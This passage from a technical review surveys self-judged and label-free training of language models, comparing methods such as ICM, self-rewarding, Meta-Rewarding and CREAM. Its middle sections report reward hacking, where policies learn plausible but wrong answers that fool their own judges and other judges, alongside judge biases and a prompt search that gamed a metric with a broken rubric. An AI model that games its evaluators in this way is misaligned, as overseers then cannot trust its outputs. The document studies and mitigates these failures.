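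The judge was also considerably more accurate than chance from the start. Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy of 67% gives an average signal of 0.34, enough for 2,000 pairs to teach a widely shared preference. But the 67% seems to describe the released model, and the training loop used the fine-tuned model as the judge, whose accuracy could have been higher or lower.

In the printed example, a high-school student asks whether her former boyfriend, who is also her best friend, has "friendzoned" her. The starting model left out her question and wrote that he has a new girlfriend. The trained model included the question and correctly wrote that he is dating an ex-girlfriend. It also wrote that he still wants the student and keeps telling her so, although in the post those messages came before the news about his girlfriend. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary, judging that it captured her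 situation more accurately. The criteria in the judging prompt are coverage, accuracy and serving the post's purpose, so the model may well have learned to follow them more often in its own writing.

### Finding labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels that make sense together instead of asking a model to judge one pair at a time. ICM starts from a pretrained model with no instruction tuning. For preferences, the model labels claims such as "Summary A is better than Summary B" as true or false.

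ICM gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(label | item, all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label after reading the others. If it predicts each of three labels with a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.32. If the labels follow no pattern that it recognises and each probability is only 0.6, the sum is −1.53. Labels that express a single idea, such as "good summaries state the question", therefore score higher. Marking every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

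The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, ICM

- picks an item, which may already have a label
- gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others
- repairs any contradictions by trying the consistent alternatives
- keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes keeps it if the score falls.

The search sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from an early mistake. It accepts a drop of 1 with probability e^(−1/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search. That probability is 61% at a temperature of 2 and 14% at 0.5. The model is then trained on the resulting labels in the usual way.

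With Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on correct labels for checking solutions to mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdsourced labels for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. This last comparison somewhat favoured ICM, since only one annotator labelled each training pair while the test labels were the majority view of four. The result is still useful to a team deciding whether to buy cheap labels. The results seemed too good to the researchers, so they repeated the experiments with the labels deleted from the data file, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

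The largest experiment used ICM to replace the human labels in RLHF. A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one whose reward model was trained on production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so it is unclear whether people would also have rated the two assistants about equally.

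This result separates the need for human preference labels from the need for a separate reward model, two questions that OSP combines. The assistant was trained with a separate reward model and ordinary reinforcement learning, but no human preference labels. RLHF can therefore work without such labels if the language model is capable enough to produce good ones. The 5,000 pairs also outnumbered those in either of OSP's 2% data sets. If RLHF failed in OSP's runs mainly because its reward model had too few labels, a capable model might have supplied the rest.

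ICM fails when the model would not guess the wanted preference. The researchers built a set of poem pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. ICM did no better than chance when the prompt asked only which poem was better, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with quality. Similarly, a model can find a widely shared standard for a good summary, but it needs an instruction or some labels to learn a local rule, such as a hospital's requirement that every summary begin with changes in medication. ICM also did somewhat worse than correct labels on the misconceptions task with an 8-billion-parameter model, though not with a 70-billion-parameter one, which suggests that ICM depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

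*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a later theoretical paper, helps explain both the success and the failure. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as ways of making a model's behaviour more coherent, meaning more probable as a whole under the pretrained model. Coherence acts as a preference for simple explanations. Suppose ten labels fit both "the better summary states the question" and "the better summary contains an even number of words". The first rule should be far more probable under a pretrained model, so favouring coherence avoids overfitting to the second. In the sun poems, the less probable rule is the right one. The paper also classes the full training process as semi-supervised, even though the search for coherence uses no labels.

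### Confidence and majority votes

Most recent work on training without labels concerns mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where the final answer is short and a program can check it. The reward can come from a majority vote among the model's attempts, as in test-time reinforcement learning. If nine of 16 attempts give 42 and seven give 36, training favours 42, even if the correct answer is 36. Other methods reward an attempt for confidence, measured by how concentrated its token probabilities are, so the attempts don't need to agree.

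Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* by training four models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding. Self-certainty and low entropy both measure confidence, and the last column shows results from training with the correct answers.

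| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Low entropy | Majority vote | Averaged vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.9 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.8 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

The averaged vote is Wang and colleagues' own method, shown in its best version for each model. It is meant to reduce noise in majority voting, where the reward for an attempt depends on which 15 others are grouped with it. When they placed the same correct attempt in 100 different groups, it won the vote in some and lost in others. Their method samples 16 extra attempts and averages the outcome over many possible groups, so a correct but uncommon answer still receives some credit.

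Every method improved every model, and training on mathematics also raised scores in other subjects. But Wang and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on 500 problems with known answers. That choice matters most for the two confidence rewards, because validation accuracy under both rose and then collapsed. Three of the four models also had not been instruction-tuned, so some of their gains may come from learning the expected answer format, as in Song and colleagues' experiments.

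The collapse shows how limited Fu and colleagues' guarantee is. They cite the work that introduced the low-entropy reward as an example of the kind they analyse. A model trained to be confident can become steadily more confident while its accuracy falls, and the training would still count as a success under their theorem.

Majority voting performed better than the confidence rewards, but it doesn't suit open-ended writing. Confidence rewards can score any text, but they produced the smallest gains for all four models, even on problems where the most likely answer is often correct. For summaries and advice, a model with no preference labels has to rely on the kind of judgement that OSP and ICM use, and how well it judges depends on what it learned before it started judging its own outputs.

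## Can a model learn to fool its own judge?

A model that judges its own answers uses the same knowledge for writing and judging. If it has wrongly learned that a sponge cake sinks only when someone opens the oven early, it will write that in its baking advice and score the advice highly when judging. Such shared errors do more damage than random ones because training selects answers that the judge wrongly scores highly.

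Suppose a policy writes 100 summaries of the flatmate post, and ten of them invent a reason for the move. A judge that errs at random keeps the same proportion of both kinds, so about 10% of the summaries that training rewards still have an invented reason. Suppose instead that the judge treats an invented reason as a sign of thoroughness, and keeps 90% of those summaries but only half of the others. It keeps nine with an invented reason and 45 without, which raises the share to 17%. If the trained policy matches that share and the same judge filters the new summaries, the share rises to 26%.

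Some consistent errors are harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a judge that adds the same bonus to every score but still ranks the answers correctly. An error does harm when the policy can produce more of whatever the judge overrates. In a commercial system that Wahi describes, an automatic search for better prompts found one that made a model use words that the judge scored highly. The judge then passed 80.0% of the model's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

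### Length, position and style

The best-known example is a preference for longer answers, which Zhai and colleagues noticed in OSP's judge. Newer judges may have less of it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers that experts had compared. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was at most 0.01. That is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often somewhat better, so even an unbiased judge would choose them more often.

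Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a much stronger association with length. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question. Answers twice as long tended to rank 1.3 places higher. Some of that may reflect quality, since a longer medical answer can be more complete. Neither experiment trained a policy on the verdicts, but even a weak preference for length could matter in training because the policy could lengthen every answer.

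Position bias varies between judges. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the questions, so consistent verdicts are not evidence that a judge is impartial.

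Position bias can also change direction. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping two summaries changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict in 329 cases, and the judge favoured the second position in 273 of them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test, the same model favoured the first position on 21 of 29 questions, so a fixed correction would be unreliable. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, as two samples from one policy often are.

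A policy can't choose where its answers appear in the judging prompt, so position bias is hard to exploit if the judge compares each pair in both orders, as in OSP. A judge that always chose the first answer would give an average preference strength of 0.5, so the pair would provide no information about which answer is better. Length and style biases are more dangerous because the policy controls the length and style of its answers.

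The third bias is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own answers above others that people consider equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), this bias increased with a model's ability to recognise its own text. Ansari and colleagues measured it by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

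Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for that test. The judges therefore seem to respond to familiar style or reasoning rather than to the author's name. In self-judging, a frozen judge may likewise prefer the answer that sounds more like its own writing, even though both answers in a pair come from the same policy. This would push the policy towards answers the original model was already likely to write.

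### Is self-preference a mistake?

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but it also had the best average rank across all eight judges. Ansari and colleagues account for differences in answer quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. They can't say which judges were right because the physicians' review was still incomplete.

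In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used problems with checkable answers and examined comparisons in which exactly one of two models had answered correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a competition mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer in 86% of cases. Both figures can hold because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The second figure matters more for self-judging because it shows how rarely the model catches its own mistakes when it has a correct answer to compare them with.

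Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dispute that such votes show self-preference, because a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to vote again. They counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

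On one set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Gemma-2-9B gave its own 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave other models'. Across the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some judges underrate their own answers, and *UDA* (2025) measured biases from −38% to +90% on the Arena Hard benchmark.

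The dispute matters for choosing a remedy. If the judge errs because it recognizes its own writing, a judge from another model family should help. If it errs because it is uncertain, a more capable judge should help. But in either case, self-training can reward a wrong answer, because it uses the judge's decision regardless of the reason for it.

### A hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when training exploits such errors. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, in a format that suppressed its usual reasoning. As judge, the same model read each answer with its brief working and scored it from 0 to 1, accepting answers that scored 0.5 or more. DPO then trained the policy to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. Neither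 the policy nor the judge had access to the correct answers.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. The policy's accuracy, which Zhou checked against the hidden answer key, went from 21% to 20%.

The judge was unreliable even before training, when its pass rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by 0.51. Training widened this gap by another 0.23. To find out whether the judge or the answers had changed, Zhou gave the trained policy's wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a sample of 128 problems, the frozen judge accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training. Freezing the judge, as OSP does, would therefore not have prevented the problem.

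The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average after training, so a length penalty would not have caught them. They were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic.

In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, which is good evidence that the judge's rewards caused the increase. But even with perfect rewards, accuracy rose by only 0.03, so the setup gave the policy little chance to improve at mathematics. The flat accuracy under self-judging therefore does not show that self-judging can never improve a model's accuracy.

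### Why accurate policies are less exposed

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate counts correct answers that the judge accepts and wrong answers that it accepts:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

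Roytburg and colleagues divide a judge's self-preference into the same two parts, credit for bad answers minus missing credit for good ones. In Zhou's experiment before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036, so the gap was

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

After training, f was 0.906 in the run with the weakest effect. With an accuracy of 0.202 and m at 0.035, the formula gives 0.716, slightly below the average of 0.735 for all three runs.

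Since the pass rate f can't exceed 1 and m can't be negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. This bound holds for any judge by arithmetic, so no experiment could falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can test how close training brings the gap to the bound, and whether a bound calculated from the accuracy before training, as in the table, still holds afterwards.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
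|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning written out | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap was small where the policy was already accurate because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge had not necessarily become reliable, since it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training when reasoning was written out. A self-judging policy is therefore most at risk on problems near the limit of its ability, which are also the problems where it has the most to gain from training.

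When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat. The pass rate did not rise in the other two runs. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, probably because it was a strict judge that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### Would a different judge catch the errors?

Zhou next gave the original experiment's answers to judges that were not used in training. The figures are the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the weakest effect. The ensemble accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accept it.

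| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Ensemble of three families | 44 | 55 |

Using a larger judge or one from another family did not solve the problem. The policy had never trained against these judges, yet all of them accepted its new mistakes more often than its earlier ones. A model's tendency to favor its own writing doesn't easily explain this. The result suggests that the judges accept similar kinds of plausible error.

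The ensemble still accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run, and an average of 65% across all three runs. Multiplying the three judges' individual rates shows that, if their errors had been independent, the ensemble would have accepted about 24% before training and 47% afterwards. Correlated errors therefore explain much of the ensemble's weakness at the start. After training, even independent errors would not have made the ensemble reliable, because the individual judges had become too easy to fool.

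Coste and colleagues had reduced over-optimisation with reward-model ensembles, so Zhou also tried using the ensemble's verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers the ensemble accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the ensemble, the share rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, but it had not become more accurate.

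Zhou's mathematical explanation assumes that each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and that all the judges agree on what looks plausible. The panel as a whole is then also more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection. Requiring a unanimous vote raises the standard, but the judges are still measuring plausibility. The argument doesn't cover a judge that checks something else, for example by running a program.

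A model can fool its own judge even without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. Choosing a program the judge accepted, instead of one at random, barely changed the share that passed hidden tests, from 27% to 29%, but it widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 20 to 59 percentage points.

### Making the judge answer first

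A judge can still be fooled when it is told to solve each problem itself before giving a verdict. Zhou tried this on 128 problems, and the judge accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. It could solve about 93% of such problems on its own, so seeing a proposed answer evidently influenced its calculation.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer first, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, cut false acceptances from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers accepted 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

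A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, here about 7%. The actual rate of 71.9% was about ten times that limit, which shows that the judge had not worked independently despite being instructed to.

Zhou then repeated the training with the blind judge's verdict as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy barely changed.

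The repair looked unusually effective in this setup because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved 20%. A policy that can reason as well as its judge will make fewer mistakes, but the judge will be more likely to share them. The repair also requires a judge that can do the task. On the coding problems, making Qwen3-1.7B commit to its own solution first widened the gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step narrowed the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.23.

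More fundamentally, the repair, like majority voting, needs a short final answer that software can match exactly, so it doesn't work for summaries or advice.

### What if there is no answer key?

Preferences have no hidden answer key, but the judge can still approve of a larger share of answers than people do, just as a pass rate can exceed accuracy. If people already like most of the policy's summaries, the judge can't overstate their quality by much. The gap can be large on difficult advice, where people would reject most of the answers, and detecting it requires asking them.

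OSP may resist the problem somewhat better than Zhou's procedure, because its loss gives little weight to uncertain verdicts. But if the judge confidently prefers a summary with an invented reason for the move, training will still teach the policy to invent reasons.

Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric in advance and leaves this for future work. For the flatmate post, the judge might first write that a good summary must mention the move in March, the flatmate's rent and the question of how to tell her. It would then check each summary against that list, making it less likely to overlook a missing fact because the writing is fluent. But the list would still reflect the judge's own idea of what matters, and checking summaries against it would still require judgement.

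Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers almost as much with a five-point rubric (by 1.22 places) as without one (by 1.26). The rubric used general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, so criteria written for one particular post might reduce the bias more.

Even the strongest models disagree with people fairly often when judging open-ended answers. Norman and colleagues measured agreement between their 21 judges and experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on open-ended questions. On a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong, the best judge reached 0.88, although the weakest scored only 0.27. Disagreement isn't always an error by the judge, since people also disagree with one another, but it means a policy could learn to produce answers that the judge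 rates highly and people don't.

Human ratings can also fail as a safeguard if the optimiser targets them directly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its code-quality scores closer to reference scores. Engineers had scored 15 of the 54 code collections, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the rest. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 every time. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

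This is a field report from one company's small test sets, and it concerns prompts rather than a policy trained on its own preferences. A closer test would collect human ratings on the policy's new answers and keep them out of training, as Zhou did with the answer key. Annotators could label 200 pairs from the SFT model and 200 from the trained policy. If the judge agreed with them on 62% of the first set and 50% of the second, the 12-point drop would just exceed the margin of error of about ten points and would suggest that the policy had moved towards answers its judge can't assess. Labels from the seed data couldn't show this because they describe answers written before training.

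Zhou's results also weaken the case for using another language model as the final evaluator. Llama and Gemma took no part in training Zhou's first policy, but its mistakes fooled them more often after training than before. GPT-4 likewise took no part in training OSP's self-trained Mistral model, whose summaries it preferred 95% of the time. Some of that preference could reflect biases that GPT-4 shares with Mistral, and people would have to compare the summaries with the original posts to determine how much.

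## Does the improvement last over repeated rounds?

Zhou's policy learned to exploit its judge's errors within two rounds of training. Further rounds also make judging harder because the differences between answers get smaller. At first, one summary of the flatmate post may mention the move while another leaves it out. After a few successful rounds, nearly every summary mentions the move, and the judgment has to depend on smaller details, such as whether a summary explains that the flatmate can't pay the rent alone.

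A frozen judge like OSP's may not be able to distinguish between later answers using the standard that worked for early ones. A judge that changes with the policy might learn to detect finer differences, or it might learn to favor whatever the policy now writes.

### Two rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues let the judge change with the policy because they expected a frozen reward model to limit how far the policy could improve. They count three iterations, but the first is supervised fine-tuning on the seed data. Only the second and third use DPO to train the model on its own judgments.

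In each of those rounds, Llama 2 70B writes four answers to every new prompt and scores each answer three times. Under the judging prompt, an answer can earn one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, clear organisation and expert quality. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair, unless they tie. This produced 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

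The model's accuracy as a judge depended heavily on the wording of the judging prompt. Before any training on judging examples, its accuracy was 65.1% with the additive prompt and 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described each score as a level of quality. Ties presumably counted as errors, which would explain why the second figure is so far below 50%.

| Training so far | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | Judge accuracy (%) | Average answer length |
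|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | not given | 65.1 | not given |
| Example answers and judging examples | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| First self-judged round | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| Second self-judged round | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled over the two rounds, but so did the length of the answers, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and overall they also preferred the later models' answers.

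The judge improved much less than the policy. Human rankings in the seed data raised its accuracy by 13.6 points, while the two self-judged rounds added 3.0. With 541 evaluation examples, the margin of error is about three points, so the later gain is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues added no new judging examples in those rounds, and they suggest that the model's judging improved because it got better at following instructions in general.

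Some other skills declined slightly. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on difficult school science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions people typed into a search engine. Scores on a broad test of academic knowledge did not change. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually but did not run enough rounds to find out when.

### Training the judge as well

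According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), improvement levels off because this method trains the model to write better answers but never directly trains it to judge. The paper gives the same model a third role as a meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgements of one answer and chooses the more accurate one.

Suppose the model judges a summary of the flatmate post eleven times. One judgement gives it 3 points because it omits the rent, and another gives it 5 for being clear and fluent. The meta-judge receives the summary, both judgements and the scoring criteria, and ideally picks the first judgement. After the meta-judge compares judgements in both orders, the best and worst form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model to judge more like the winner. For each prompt, the method uses the answer whose scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it.

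The method also discourages long answers by picking the shortest answer with a score close to the highest as the winner and the longest answer with a score close to the lowest as the loser.

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples, and ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts. The baseline was self-rewarding with the same kind of length control. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

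| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Self-rewarding almost stopped improving in the fourth round, while Meta-Rewarding gained another four points. Average answer length barely changed, so these gains are more convincing than those of Yuan and colleagues, which were not corrected for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

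It is less clear that a better judge produced the advantage. Meta-Rewarding trained the judge only in the first two rounds, but its lead was 0.6 points after the third round and grew to four points in the last. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time, compared with 53% for the baseline's judge, with a margin of error of more than seven points. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last into the later rounds.

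The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it increasingly chose whichever judgement came first. Training on these choices made the judge more generous, raising its average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. If nearly every summary gets close to full marks, the scores do little to separate better summaries from worse ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* identifies these biases as obstacles to further improvement. Adding a meta-judge moved the problem from the judge to the meta-judge, because nothing outside the model corrected the meta-judge.

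### Softening labels when successive judges disagree

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) blame overconfident labels when the improvement does not last. If a model chooses arbitrarily between two equally good summaries, DPO treats the choice as certain. The next model learns from that choice and then labels the data for the following round. The researchers found overconfident labels especially damaging in models of about seven billion parameters.

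Their remedy uses the previous round's model as a second opinion. Both it and the current model rank five answers to each prompt by implicit reward. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two models agree on the order of eight pairs, the consistency C is 0.8. Averaged over all the prompts, C sets how firmly training trusts the labels:

loss = −[ C log p̂ + (1 − C) log(1 − p̂) ]

This is OSP's loss with C in place of the judged strength q. But q varies from pair to pair, while Wang and colleagues' printed algorithm uses one average C for the entire round. This average makes training more cautious when the two models often disagree, but it doesn't treat the doubtful pairs differently from the rest.

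The CREAM paper compared its method with a version of self-rewarding that also judges by implicit reward, because judging from a prompt made models of this size worse from the first round. Both methods began with about 3,400 human-written examples and then used unlabelled prompts, many from the training sets of the five test benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for Llama 3, which scored 80.2% before the first self-judged round.

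| Self-judged round | Self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

Ordinary self-rewarding raised accuracy by less than a point in the first round, then lowered it by more than twelve. A developer who stopped after one round would have reported a success. CREAM peaked in the third round and lost only a point afterwards. Llama 2 started lower, at 49.4%, and declined sooner under self-rewarding, which reduced its accuracy to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%.

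Part of CREAM's benefit comes from gentler training. When Wang and colleagues cut the weight of the DPO loss to a quarter, Llama 3 reached 81.3% after two rounds, compared with 80.7% at full weight. Setting C by hand also gave 81.3%. CREAM scored two points higher than that, which suggests that adjusting C from round to round helps.

The first round is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report an initial C of 0.39, although another of their tables gives 0.73 for the first two models. At 0.39, the loss would train the policy to slightly prefer the answer that its judge had ranked last, yet accuracy rose. This may be because of how they calculate the first C. No earlier trained judge exists, so they compare the ranking by implicit reward with a ranking by log-probability under the original model. The implicit reward subtracts that same log-probability, so the two rankings will often conflict.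 Reversing the judge's choice could then favour answers that were already likely under the original model, which would also be a form of sharpening.

Agreement between successive models is also weak evidence that either is right. From the second round onwards, C was between 0.81 and 0.92, but judge accuracy never exceeded 70%. A model trained on its predecessor's labels will share many of its judgments, including wrong ones. CREAM therefore protects best against errors that change from round to round. If both models consistently prefer summaries with an invented reason for the move, C will be high and CREAM will treat the labels as reliable.

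### Longer training

None of these preference experiments goes beyond five self-judged rounds. Longer experiments use reasoning tasks, where researchers can check the model's answers throughout training even when the model never sees the correct ones.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems, using the majority vote among the model's own answers in place of the correct answers. At each step, the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each. Test accuracy at first rose as fast as in training with the correct answers, to about twice the original model's. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, between a third and just over half of one pass through the problems, and then collapsed. When the model was trained with the correct answers, accuracy continued to improve.

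After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Attempts are rewarded for matching the majority answer, so if every attempt at every problem ends in 42, every attempt earns the full reward regardless of the question.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with five different rewards that use only the model's own outputs. In the paper's idealised update with β at 1, each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, about 2.7. If 56% of attempts give that answer at first, its share rises to 78%, then 90%, then 96%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Real updates are smaller but move in the same direction. Like Fu and colleagues' convergence result, this describes the model's growing confidence and doesn't show that its accuracy improves.

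Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. Most of the early improvement therefore came from making the model more reliable on problems it already tended to get right.

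The rewards failed in different ways:

- majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually
- rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short
- rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

He and colleagues also varied the training temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts. Some settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. This is strong evidence that better settings alone would not allow such training to continue indefinitely.

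Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for the 600 steps that He and colleagues tested, while training on 512 or more did not. With 32 problems, the policy moved half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as it did with 512. They suggest that the model can memorise a few problems without changing how it answers others. In one run, nearly all the majority answers to the 32 problems were wrong, yet accuracy on other problems still improved.

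These results are a reason for caution about self-judged preferences, but they don't test them directly. The analysis by He and colleagues excludes general self-rewarding methods like that of Yuan and colleagues. A judge that compares summaries with a post uses more information than a vote does. OSP's frozen judge can still be exploited, but it would not start approving identical summaries just because the policy wrote them more often.

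### When the judge is not to blame

Performance can decline even when the reward is correct. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs and rewarded only those that an external grader accepted. The share of problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but shorter runs showed the same pattern with several random seeds and with a three-billion-parameter model.

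Lin attributes the collapse to the optimisation itself, which narrowed the policy around a few rewarded patterns until it lost more general programming skills. Penalties for moving away from the earlier model did not prevent this. The experiments used a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. A newer one, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt, gave better final results, but with either algorithm, accuracy at the end of a 20-step run was about 17 points below its peak.

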